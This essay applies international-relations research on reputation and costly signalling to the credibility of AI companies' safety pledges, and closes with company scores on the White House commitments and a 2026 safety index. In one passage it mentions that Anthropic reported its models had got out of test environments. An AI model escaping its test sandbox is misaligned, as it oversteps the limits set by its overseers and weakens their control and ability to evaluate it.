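In a study of the crises that preceded the Second World War, Press found that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. Hitler seemed to contradict this in 1939, the year after Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia, when he said, "Our enemies are worms. I saw them in Munich." The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'* follows Press in replying that Hitler and his military reasoned largely from the balance of forces. Hitler still thought Munich worth citing, which counts against any claim that the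 Allies' past behaviour played no part, but the remark doesn't establish whether he would have acted differently without the agreement.

In his later book, quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, Press also noted that leaders take care to keep their own commitments because they expect adversaries to be watching, yet pay no attention to whether those adversaries keep theirs. An AI company could make the same mistake and spend years building a record that its rivals never consult.

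An observer who reasoned like the leaders Press studied would ask only whether a company has the means to keep a pledge and a present interest in keeping it. A company loses most by holding back a finished model when a competitor is close, so the observer would doubt the pledge most just when it mattered, however well the company had behaved before. The observer would believe it only if a law, a contract or angry customers changed what the company stood to gain.

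### The statistical reply

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, argue that the sceptics missed evidence of reputation by focusing on documents written during crises. Leaders know an adversary's past conduct before a crisis begins, and have already used it to estimate how much the adversary cares about the issue. During the crisis they discuss new information, such as troop movements. The documents therefore contain discussion of the adversary's interests but little mention of the conduct from which leaders inferred them. Press's contrast between interests and reputation is misleading if leaders infer an adversary's interests from its reputation.

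Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina's foreign minister believed that Britain would not fight, because it had dealt with other colonial problems since the Suez crisis of 1956 without using force. Argentine officials discussed this history before the invasion. Once the invasion had begun, they said only that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them. A study confined to the weeks between the invasion and the arrival of the British fleet would have found no direct evidence that reputation mattered.

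Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied how often countries started new disputes, using a data set of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. They gave each country a score for backing down, which was 1 in the year after it yielded without using force and fell by 0.1 a year to 0. They counted a country as challenged only when another country started the dispute, since a government that has just backed down may start one to repair its image. They also allowed for military strength, distance, alliances, type of government and the number of disputes the country had recently been in.

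| Comparison | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| A country that yielded last year, against one that had not yielded in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same comparison, leaving out the challenger to which the country had yielded | About 60% higher |
| A country that yielded over territory last year, against one that had not done so in ten years (new territorial disputes only) | More than 15 times as high |
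| A country with no military victory in ten years, against one that won a victory last year | 50% higher |

An alternative score used the whole record. It subtracted victories from retreats and divided the result by all disputes, weighting recent ones more heavily. For example, if a country backed down last year, won a war six years ago and had no other disputes in the past decade, the retreat has a weight of 0.9 and the victory 0.4. Its score is (0.9 − 0.4)/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.38, on a scale from −1 (only victories) to 1 (only retreats). This version gave similar results.

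The association is strong, but it does not prove that challengers were reacting to a country's record. Before the two scholars accounted for how many disputes a country had been in, the apparent effect of backing down was larger, at more than two and a half times, so part of it came from some countries being more active. They still found an effect when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. Even so, a government in temporary trouble at home might both back down and attract challengers, who could see the trouble without consulting its record.

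The results also limit the traditional view. Retreats over other matters had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on new territorial disputes, and the pattern did not appear at all in disputes over policy. Ted Hopf had earlier found that Soviet leaders inferred nothing about American behaviour in Europe or East Asia from American behaviour in peripheral regions. A sceptic who answered Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States had to intervene in one country to coerce another. The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Similarly, a company's habit of publishing safety reports on time should help an official predict whether the next report will be punctual, but should be much less useful for predicting whether the company will cancel a launch.

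Observers can learn from disputes they had no part in. In *How Reputation Matters in International Relations*, Crescenzi gives the example of Tsar Alexander, who was influenced by Napoleon's conduct towards other states when he anticipated the French invasion of Russia in 1812. A regulator in Brussels could similarly study how a company had treated regulators in Washington. The weaker effect on bystanders in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data suggests that the Brussels regulator would give this evidence less weight than a promise the company had broken to Brussels.

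### Promises to pay and promises to allies

Sovereign debt is a closer parallel to a safety pledge than resolve is, because a company keeps a safety pledge by forgoing something it wants, while a state shows resolve by fighting. A government that borrows abroad receives the money at once and promises to repay it later, when it may prefer to spend the money at home and its lenders have few ways to force repayment. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note in War on the Rocks that researchers have found evidence that reputation matters in debt markets.

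The main work on this subject is Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), which studies foreign lending across three centuries. Tomz argues that investors judge a government's payments in light of the conditions at the time. He distinguishes stalwarts, which pay in good times and bad, from fair-weather borrowers, which pay only in good times, and lemons, which may default even then.

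A simplified example shows why conditions matter. Suppose a lender thinks a new borrower is equally likely to be a stalwart, a fair-weather borrower or a lemon, and that lemons never pay. If the borrower pays in a boom, the lender can rule out a lemon, and the chance that it is a stalwart rises from a third to a half. Ten more payments in the boom leave that chance at a half, because a fair-weather borrower would have made them too. One payment in a depression would make the lender certain that the borrower is a stalwart. If the borrower defaults in the depression, the lender knows it is not a stalwart but may still lend to it as long as it keeps paying in booms.

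An AI company that delays a launch while it has a comfortable lead is like a borrower who repays during a boom, when repaying is easy. If the company stops delaying launches once a competitor is about to overtake it, it may still be credible when it promises a smaller sacrifice, such as running a test that takes a week.

Countries that keep their alliance commitments also attract more partners and get better terms than countries that break them, according to research reported by Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo. These studies of debt and alliances are the best historical evidence that a record of keeping promises brings later benefits. But creditors and allies have advantages that those judging AI companies lack. A missed payment is easy to see, and interest rates reflect how likely lenders think repayment is. There is no comparable market measure for safety pledges. A borrower that defaults may also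 need the same lenders again within a few years, whereas a lab that expects one decisive lead may think it will never need its reputation afterwards.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

People within a government may read the same adversary differently. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) compares how political leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary's long-term intentions. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three periods: the 1930s, when Britain faced Nazi Germany, and the Carter administration and Reagan's second term, when the United States faced the Soviet Union.

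She compared three explanations. Observers might watch whether an adversary takes actions that require a sacrifice, such as withdrawing troops or signing a binding treaty, or they might watch its military strength. They might instead pay selective attention. Leaders would then rely on vivid personal information and their own theories of the adversary, while intelligence services would rely on whatever they measure best, usually weapons. The cases fitted selective attention best.

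During Carter's presidency, the Soviet Union took costly actions that suggested opposite intentions. It signed a treaty limiting its strategic forces in June 1979, invaded Afghanistan at the end of that year, and kept building up its military throughout the period. Yarhi-Milo found that Carter, his national security adviser and his secretary of state judged Soviet intentions much as selective attention predicts. The intelligence services concentrated on Soviet forces, which fits both selective attention and the simpler idea that military strength is a sensible guide to intentions.

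Selective attention can also make reassurance harder. Yarhi-Milo expects leaders who already distrust an adversary to treat even a gesture that requires real sacrifice as a trick, or as something the adversary did for economic or domestic reasons. She argues, contrary to signalling theory, that some leaders will not revise their beliefs at all after such a gesture, because the evidence is dull or does not fit their theory of how the adversary behaves. A government that regards a company's safety talk as marketing may therefore view a safety measure the same way, even if it cost the company a quarter's revenue.

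*The Personal Touch* (Hall and Yarhi-Milo, 2012) argues that leaders treat the impressions they form in personal meetings as credible signs of sincerity, even though a good impression can be easy to make. The paper examines how Neville Chamberlain judged Germany in the late 1930s and how Reagan judged the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. In a letter quoted by Scroll.in, Chamberlain told his sister that Hitler had struck him as "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Hitler broke his word within months by occupying the rest of Czechoslovakia. Hall and Yarhi-Milo use John F. Kennedy's 1961 meeting with Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna to illustrate that impressions can also count against the other side.

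Robert Jervis remarked in his introduction to *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019) that every negotiator he had talked to stressed personal relations with the other side. This shows that negotiators find such relations important, but it is not evidence that they judge people well. Yarhi-Milo also did not examine whether the leaders and intelligence services she studied reached correct conclusions.

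If the same division exists in judging AI companies, a president who has met a chief executive several times will rely on those meetings, while government scientists will rely on tests of the company's models. Both can miss something important, because a sincere manner is no evidence of competence and tests reveal little about intentions. This is conjecture, since Yarhi-Milo left out the nearest equivalent to a company's pledge, public statements that could bring audience costs. Her observers were also all Western democracies judging dictatorships, because archives elsewhere were too thin, so her findings are a poor guide to how Beijing would judge an American company.

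### Whether reputation belongs to the leader or the state

A leader's record should lose much of its value when the leader leaves office if observers attach that record to the person. Historical studies disagree about how much value it loses. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had backed down was about as likely to face a challenge after the responsible leader left as before. Danielle Lupton argues in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) that new leaders build their own reputations, separate from those of their predecessors and states, through what they say and do in foreign policy.

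In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) offer a way to reconcile these findings by proposing that reputation attaches most to whoever has the most influence over the decision. An absolute ruler's record should therefore affect mainly that ruler's reputation, while the record of a leader constrained by a party or parliament should have more effect on the country's.

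The researchers tested this with a survey experiment, because the leader is rarely the only thing that changes between historical cases. They recruited 1,804 people in the United States online and described a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries. They randomly varied whether one country had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether its current or previous leader had been in charge then, whether its leader had complete or very little control of foreign policy, and the balance of military power. On average, participants put the chance that the country would stand firm at 80% if it had done so before and at 35% if it had backed down.

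When the leader had complete control, past conduct moved these estimates by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 if a new one had taken over, so more than half of the effect remained after the change. Participants also gave more weight to a leader's personal record when the leader had more power. Keeping the same leader added 24 points to the effect of past conduct when that leader had complete control, and 16 when the leader had very little. In a second experiment, with a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran, the additions were 11 and 5 points.

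The exact effect sizes probably do not carry over to real governments, because the researchers told participants how much power the leader had, while diplomats often have to guess. The researchers defended the direction of the effects and suggested that officials might distinguish more sharply between leaders and countries than the public does, because officials are better informed.

Their theory can be extended to a company whose chief executive leaves. If the founder could overrule everyone else, observers should discount the company's old pledges heavily until the successor has acted under pressure. If a board or an outside trust has to approve any change to safety policy, observers should give the company's past record more weight. Renshon and colleagues add that reputation should attach more to the country when successive leaders think alike. A company whose board stays the same and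 promotes the next chief executive from within should therefore keep more of its reputation than one that hires an outsider to raise profits.

To apply this, outsiders need to know who makes the decisions. Anthropic's rule that its board must approve changes to the safety policy is some evidence, but outsiders cannot easily see whether the board would refuse a determined chief executive. They can learn more from an internal quarrel. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, argue that leaders' choices at home may shape their reputation abroad as much as their foreign policy does. A foreign ministry could likewise judge a chief executive's word partly by how that person treats employees who raise safety concerns.

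### How far the findings apply to companies

The studies of resolve are mostly about whether a state will fight, and by that standard an AI company's restraint can look like weakness. If a lab keeps a promise to postpone a model, a competitor judging its resolve may conclude that it gives way under pressure, and press harder. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that retreats invite challenges, so keeping its word could hurt a lab unless its rivals also want restraint. They caution that their work does not settle how far reputations for other traits, such as honesty and reliability, generalize.

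Companies also differ from states in being subject to a higher legal authority. No court can force a great power to honour a threat, and the political scientist Shiping Tang argued that a reputation for resolve cannot form at all without an authority above states. But a customer can sue a company over a broken contract, and a regulator can fine it for violating a statute. A company's record of obeying such rules therefore reveals less about its character than its record on voluntary pledges does.

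A company can also disappear more easily than a state, even if its name survives. A buyer can acquire a lab, keep its name and staff, and replace the people who decide on safety. The studies of leadership turnover have no close equivalent, because a new president usually inherits the same constitution, while a new owner may be able to rewrite the company's rules. Observers would do better to treat such a lab as a new actor until they know which of its old rules still bind it.

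A government may also override a promise made by one of its own companies. Officials could order a lab to keep developing a model for military use, or forbid it to share test results with a foreign inspector. Even a lab with an excellent record might then fail to keep its word, and a foreign state that studied only the lab would miss that risk. The theory of Renshon and colleagues suggests that the foreign state should look at the government's record on the decisions it controls.

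Finally, the AI industry offers few comparable cases. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had almost two centuries of disputes, so they could limit their measure to the clearest outcomes, yielding without force and winning with it. The AI industry has a handful of leading developers, whose main safety pledges date only from 2023, and few episodes in which keeping a pledge clearly required a sacrifice. Press and Yarhi-Milo could also read what officials had written to one another in private, because governments later opened their files. Most equivalent records on AI companies remain closed, so outsiders can see how a government responded to a pledge but seldom whether it believed it.

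## Experiments on what makes a promise believed

When the files are closed, researchers can still ask people to judge an invented promise and randomly vary one detail of it. Suppose half the participants read that the promise was expensive to make and the other half read that it was free. If the first half believe it more, and both groups are large, the expense is almost certainly the reason, because participants were assigned to the two versions at random. Political scientists have often used this method to study threats of war. Some experiments study peace offers instead, which are more like safety pledges because the sender promises restraint.

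### Whether voters punish a leader who backs down

A public pledge constrains its maker only if somebody penalises a breach. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, gave the first direct evidence that voters do. In survey experiments, he asked American adults to read about a country invading its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out from the start, and in another the president threatened to drive the invader back but then did nothing. The invader won either way, so only the empty threat could explain a difference in the president's ratings. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher among people who read about the threat. The penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions and grew when the president went further before backing down.

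A penalty of that size might still be too small to matter. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had shown that audience costs exist but had not compared them with what a leader would lose by going to war. They ran two large survey experiments on representative samples and measured presidential approval for every outcome of a crisis, including war. The credibility of a company's pledge depends on the same comparison. If a company would lose 5% of its customers by breaking a pledge and 20% by keeping it, the customers impose an audience cost, but the company is still better off breaking the pledge.

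The penalty in such experiments also combines two reactions. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) separated voters' dislike of inconsistency from their dislike of the threat itself, which some thought too belligerent. A company that breaks a safety pledge would face mainly the dislike of inconsistency, because it never threatened anyone. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy and colleagues, 2015) found that Americans also penalised a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, which is closer to the case of a lab that promises not to release a model and then releases it.

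Historical research offers less support. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian whom Quek cites, studied a dozen great-power crises and concluded in 2012 that it was hard to find any in which audience costs played much of a role. Historians may find few punishments because leaders who expect voters to punish an empty threat avoid making one. But audience costs make a threat more credible only if the adversary expects voters to punish a bluff, and the records would probably contain some trace of that reasoning.

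Every respondent in the experiments also knows exactly what the president promised and what he did, which real politics does not guarantee. A real leader can word a threat vaguely or claim that circumstances have changed, and AI companies can do the same when a pledge lets them set their own thresholds.

A penalty restrains leaders only if they expect it. Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, which covered 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public. The elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. If chief executives misread their customers to a similar degree, outsiders trying to predict whether a company will keep its word need to know both what customers would tolerate and what the company's leaders think they would tolerate.

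### Which costs persuade

In December 2017, Quek tested all four mechanisms of costly signalling on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The threat's stated cost was 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly, and each participant read about only one mechanism. In the version with a reducible cost, X would recover the full cost if it carried out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to follow through, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

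| Mechanism | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 (not statistically significant) |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

A cost of 2 helped only when X could get it back. With the other three mechanisms, the average was slightly lower at 2 than at 0, though chance could explain each drop. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to pay for a full one. A very large company that announces a few million dollars for safety research similarly risks appearing unwilling to spend more.

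The reducible cost produced by far the biggest gain, but partly because it started low. At a cost of 10, it was no more convincing than tied hands. Quek had assigned people to the mechanisms at random, and a threat with a cost of 0 is free under every mechanism, so the starting points should have been about equal. Instead, they ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That 1.34 gap is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10 for any mechanism except the reducible cost. The way someone describes a signal can therefore matter as much as its cost.

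These results give some support to refundable deposits, but less to long contracts for outside monitoring, whose costs are paid in installments. Quek suggests that people may discount future costs or doubt that the sender will keep paying. Such a contract could still be worth having, because it would restrain the company for years even if it convinced nobody when it was signed.

Participants in the survey had nothing at stake, but in Quek's earlier games, players' earnings depended on their choices. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts, but their opponents were equally likely to give way with or without the payment. The price in those games was 2 on the same ten-point scale, so the result agrees with the survey's finding for small sunk costs.

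Many people also gave some weight to threats that cost nothing. In the games, 51% of online players who received a free threat backed off, as did 56% of players in a laboratory experiment at MIT. In the survey, 54% of those who read the free version of the sunk-cost threat found it credible. The survey had no version without a threat, so this figure does not show how much the words contributed. It does suggest that an AI company can expect a fair number of people to believe a free pledge.

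Quek finds real examples of reducible costs in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, and Soviet military intelligence reported an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties. Both steps would have reduced American losses in a war, though neither would have helped to win a battle. Khrushchev received the hospital report just before he wrote to propose a settlement. The same batch of intelligence included news that American forces had gone on higher alert and a journalist's leak that Washington was about to intervene, so nobody can tell how much the hospital report influenced him. An AI company could similarly prepare for a pause before it needs one, for example by writing a right to delay into its contracts with customers. It might lose some sales immediately, but a later pause would cost it less.

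### What politicians and citizens look at

*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) tested whether signals that impress the public also work on officials, surveying 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, as well as members of the public. Both tying hands and sinking costs affected how resolved a country looked to both groups. But the politicians differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and these differences were explained by their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. If the same is true of AI, a minister's general view of the industry is a better guide to how he or she will take a company's pledge than years in office.

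Real observers see a signal alongside other information. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo used a conjoint experiment, in which participants compare profiles with many randomly varied features. This lets researchers estimate the weight of each feature. The features included past behaviour, military capabilities, the stakes, signals, and traits of the country and its leader. Participants relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. Press had found in the archives that leaders judged threats by power and interests but not by past behaviour. One possible reason for the difference is that the experiment showed participants a country's record, while an official in a crisis has to recall it and think it relevant.

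The participants also judged democracies less resolved than autocracies. Audience-cost theory implies the opposite, since voters can punish elected leaders for bluffing. A group of elite decision-makers shared the public's view. A later study of Knesset members and six national samples in four democracies found that people rate democracies more highly in war than in the crises before it. Observers can evidently think an actor capable and still doubt its threats. By analogy, a rival may see a company with outspoken staff and investors as less steadfast than one whose founder decides alone, even though more people could punish the first company for breaking its word.

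People may also judge a claim by who vouches for it. In *Armies and Influence* (2024), Jost and Kertzer asked Americans to choose between conflicting advice from members of a president's cabinet. Respondents deferred heavily to advisers with military credentials, even on subjects unrelated to the military. A company that wants voters to believe its safety tests might therefore gain more from a retired general's endorsement than from that of a scientist who understands the tests. Observers who want to know whether the tests are sound should examine the results rather than rely on either endorsement.

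Ministries and company boards often judge commitments in meetings. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), a large experiment on group decisions, Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when new information arrived. First impressions in a small group may count for more than any later signal, even an expensive one. If committees treat safety pledges the same way, a company that makes a poor impression at the first meeting will find it hard to recover.

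### Promises to hold back

People may weigh evidence of restraint differently from evidence of resolve. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments on reassurance, which asked Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds. Hawkish respondents discounted cooperative signals that did not fit their view of the world, so costly signals increased polarization. Standard signalling theory implies instead that a costly enough concession should reassure suspicious people as well as trusting ones.

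Suppose a trusting official puts the chance that a lab is committed to safety at 60%, and a suspicious one puts it at 20%. The lab then does something that committed labs do three times as often as opportunistic ones. If both officials accept that ratio, the first moves to 82% and the second to 43%. But the suspicious official may think an opportunistic lab would have been just as likely to do it, perhaps for the publicity. He then stays at 20%, and the gap between the two officials grows from 40 percentage points to 62. He has made no error of logic, but his suspicion affected both his starting estimate and his reading of the evidence.

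A lab facing an observer like this might do better to ask him in advance what an opportunist would never do than to spend more on the gesture. If the lab then did what he had named, he would find it harder to dismiss.

Rivals are probably harder to reassure when they have to decide quickly. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined a time-pressure experiment with a survey, an analysis of Cold War texts and a case study of Reagan. They found that people who judge intuitively tend to favour retaliation and standing firm, while those who think carefully tend towards diplomacy. A lab with a week to respond to a rival's pause may therefore be more likely to assume the worst than one with three months.

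Negotiators can't rely on empathy either. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek surveyed people in China and the United States for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). In a security dilemma, each side takes steps to defend itself without realising how threatening those steps look to the other. They found signs of this thinking in both publics, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed the policies people preferred, but often towards escalation. Someone who imagines how frightened a rival is may conclude that the rival is about to act.

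Observers might be more easily reassured by someone they expect to say the opposite. Outsiders have more reason to take notice when a chief executive known for wanting to move fast calls for a slowdown than when a habitual critic of AI does. This works only if they have a clear idea of what the speaker usually wants. In two national survey experiments, Kertzer and two colleagues found that Americans' stereotypes of the political parties were generally weaker and less distinct on foreign affairs. A foreign official who knows little about how AI companies differ would likewise not realize that the executive's statement was surprising.

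### When an adversary's name is on the proposal

People can think less of a proposal simply because of who made it, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. In *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991), Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described a survey in which interviewers asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When the interviewers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80% when they attributed it to neutral analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

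Maoz and colleagues (2002) found the same pattern with a real peace plan. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written plan less favourably when they believed that it came from the Palestinians. They marked down terms that their own side had thought good enough to offer, though a negotiator can have good reason to discount an adversary's proposal, which may contain a deliberate loophole.

Group discussion does not seem to remove the bias. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were as susceptible as individuals to reactive devaluation and two other biases associated with hawkish policy. Neither hierarchical groups nor groups of equals were significantly less biased, and diverse groups did about as well as more uniform ones.

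Competitors may therefore rate a safety standard lower when one lab drafted it than when the same text comes from a neutral body. However, these studies measured what people thought of the terms, while credibility depends on whether people expect the other side to honour them. A government could think a company's proposed rule is excellent and still doubt that the company would follow it.

### Repairing trust after a failure

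After a company lets people down, its response can limit the damage or add to it. Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed participants a recorded interview with an applicant for an accounting job. The interviewer raised an accusation that the applicant had filed an incorrect tax return in an earlier job, either because they didn't know the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence) or on purpose (a failure of integrity). The applicant then either apologised or denied responsibility. An apology restored more trust than a denial did after the failure of competence, but a denial restored more after the failure of integrity.

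The usual explanation is that even capable people make mistakes, while honest people rarely cheat. In an invented example, a capable accountant has a 30% chance of making a serious error and a poor one has a 60% chance. An employer who was 80% sure that an applicant was capable would still be 67% sure after learning of one such error. If an honest accountant has a 2% chance of cheating and a dishonest one has a 40% chance, the employer's confidence that the applicant is honest would fall from 80% to 17% after one proven case of cheating.

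If a denial leaves the employer thinking it as likely as not that the failure happened, the employer's confidence ends up at 77% for ability and 52% for honesty. Compared with a denial, admitting the failure lowers confidence by 10 percentage points in the competence case and 35 in the integrity case. An apology also suggests that the applicant will learn from the mistake, which can easily make up for a loss of 10 points but is unlikely to make up for 35.

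Kim and colleagues also found that the advice has a limit. An earlier apology had repaired trust better than a denial when later evidence showed that the applicant was guilty, but the denial had worked better when the evidence showed innocence. A company that denies breaking a promise therefore risks ending up less trusted than if it had apologized, because leaks, audits or former employees may show that the denial was false.

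Anthropic has faced accusations about both its competence and its integrity. When it reported that its models had got out of test environments, it admitted a failure of competence, and the experiment suggests that admitting this was better for its reputation than denying it. When critics questioned its integrity for dropping its promise to pause, Karnofsky in effect denied a breach but accepted responsibility for the impression that the promise was binding. The old policy was public, so critics could check his denial against it, and a false denial would have been risky. Where there is no public text to check, an official should give little weight to a confident denial, because honest and dishonest companies both gain by making one.

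### From surveys to real decisions

Ministers and chief executives seldom take part in experiments, but this may matter less than critics assume. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of treatments tested on both political elites and the public. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions, and found that many differences in their attitudes came from the make-up of the groups rather than elites' expertise. Expertise could matter more for AI pledges, because an official needs technical knowledge to judge whether a lab's safeguards work.

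The use of imaginary situations may also be a smaller problem than it seems. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated and extended several survey experiments in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023) and found no evidence that making a situation hypothetical substantially changed the results. But adding contextual detail weakened the effects. Quek deliberately left everything out of his scenario except the threat and its cost. Officials hear a real pledge alongside market rumours, news of staff departures and the company's lobbying, so the pledge's cost will probably sway them less than the threat's cost swayed Quek's participants.

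Participants in the experiments also usually read a scenario once and answer within minutes, while regulators deal with the same companies for years. Regulators can ask questions, demand documents and see whether a chief executive's account changes. This contact should help them catch some false promises, though a skilled negotiator can also use it to win the company trust it does not deserve.

These experiments covered wars, peace plans and a job applicant, and none tested how officials or rival executives judge an AI company's pledge. Most participants also lost nothing if they misjudged a promise. A lab that wrongly believes a rival may lose its lead, so it has reason to demand stronger evidence than a survey respondent would. It may also pretend to doubt a sincere pledge to get a stronger one, which an anonymous respondent has no reason to do.

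Finally, the surveys mostly record what people believe, but a government's decision depends on more than belief. An official who thinks a pledge has a 90% chance of surviving commercial pressure may still want a law, because a 10% chance of a broken promise is too high when the harm could be catastrophic. Another official may think the pledge has only a 30% chance and still leave the company alone, because the law would take years to pass and the company is important to the economy.

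## The record of what AI companies promised and did

Outsiders can now compare some of AI companies' safety promises with what the companies did next. Wang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, covering the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and 2024.

### Scores on the White House commitments

The researchers took each of their 30 indicators from the wording of the eight commitments. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found that it had published evidence of doing what the text described, and 0 if they did not. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to identify the team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The researchers counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480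 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague promises such as "protecting children" caused much of the disagreement.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, and the rest scored 50% or less, including Apple, the last to sign, which scored 13%. The top six were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

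| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Guarding model weights | 17% or 23% |

There are two figures for model weights because the paper lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, with no points in one place and full marks in another. The average for marking AI-generated content is high partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and automatically got full marks. The other eight averaged 84%.

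All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway. Far fewer met the more demanding indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only two to show that their red-teaming covered every risk area named in the text.

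The study's main weakness is that it measures only what companies disclose. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could fulfil the other seven privately and score nothing for them. A company with 11 points has shown that it did 11 of the 30 things the study looked for, but it may have done all 30. It may even be prudent for a company not to disclose how it protects model weights, although for each of the three security indicators, at least one company described its practices well enough to meet it.

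The scores can also make a company look better than it should. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study does not show whether companies changed their behaviour because of the commitments or were already doing these things. It also treats easy and difficult promises alike, so a score of 83% does not mean an 83% chance that OpenAI will keep a promise when a competitor is about to overtake it.

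Companies' own claims that they kept their promises are even weaker evidence. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by releasing material to the public, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond public releases. Salesforce cited a scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

### Grades for safety practice in 2026

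The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, which contained 37 indicators in total. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

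| Company | Overall grade (score) | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
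| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy and research for keeping very capable AI under human control. Small changes in these grades mean little. For instance, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points.

A company can get a poor grade for doing badly on things it never promised to do. But the index does show that two companies clearly broke their promises. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu.ai, promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that neither had done so by June 2026.

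The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

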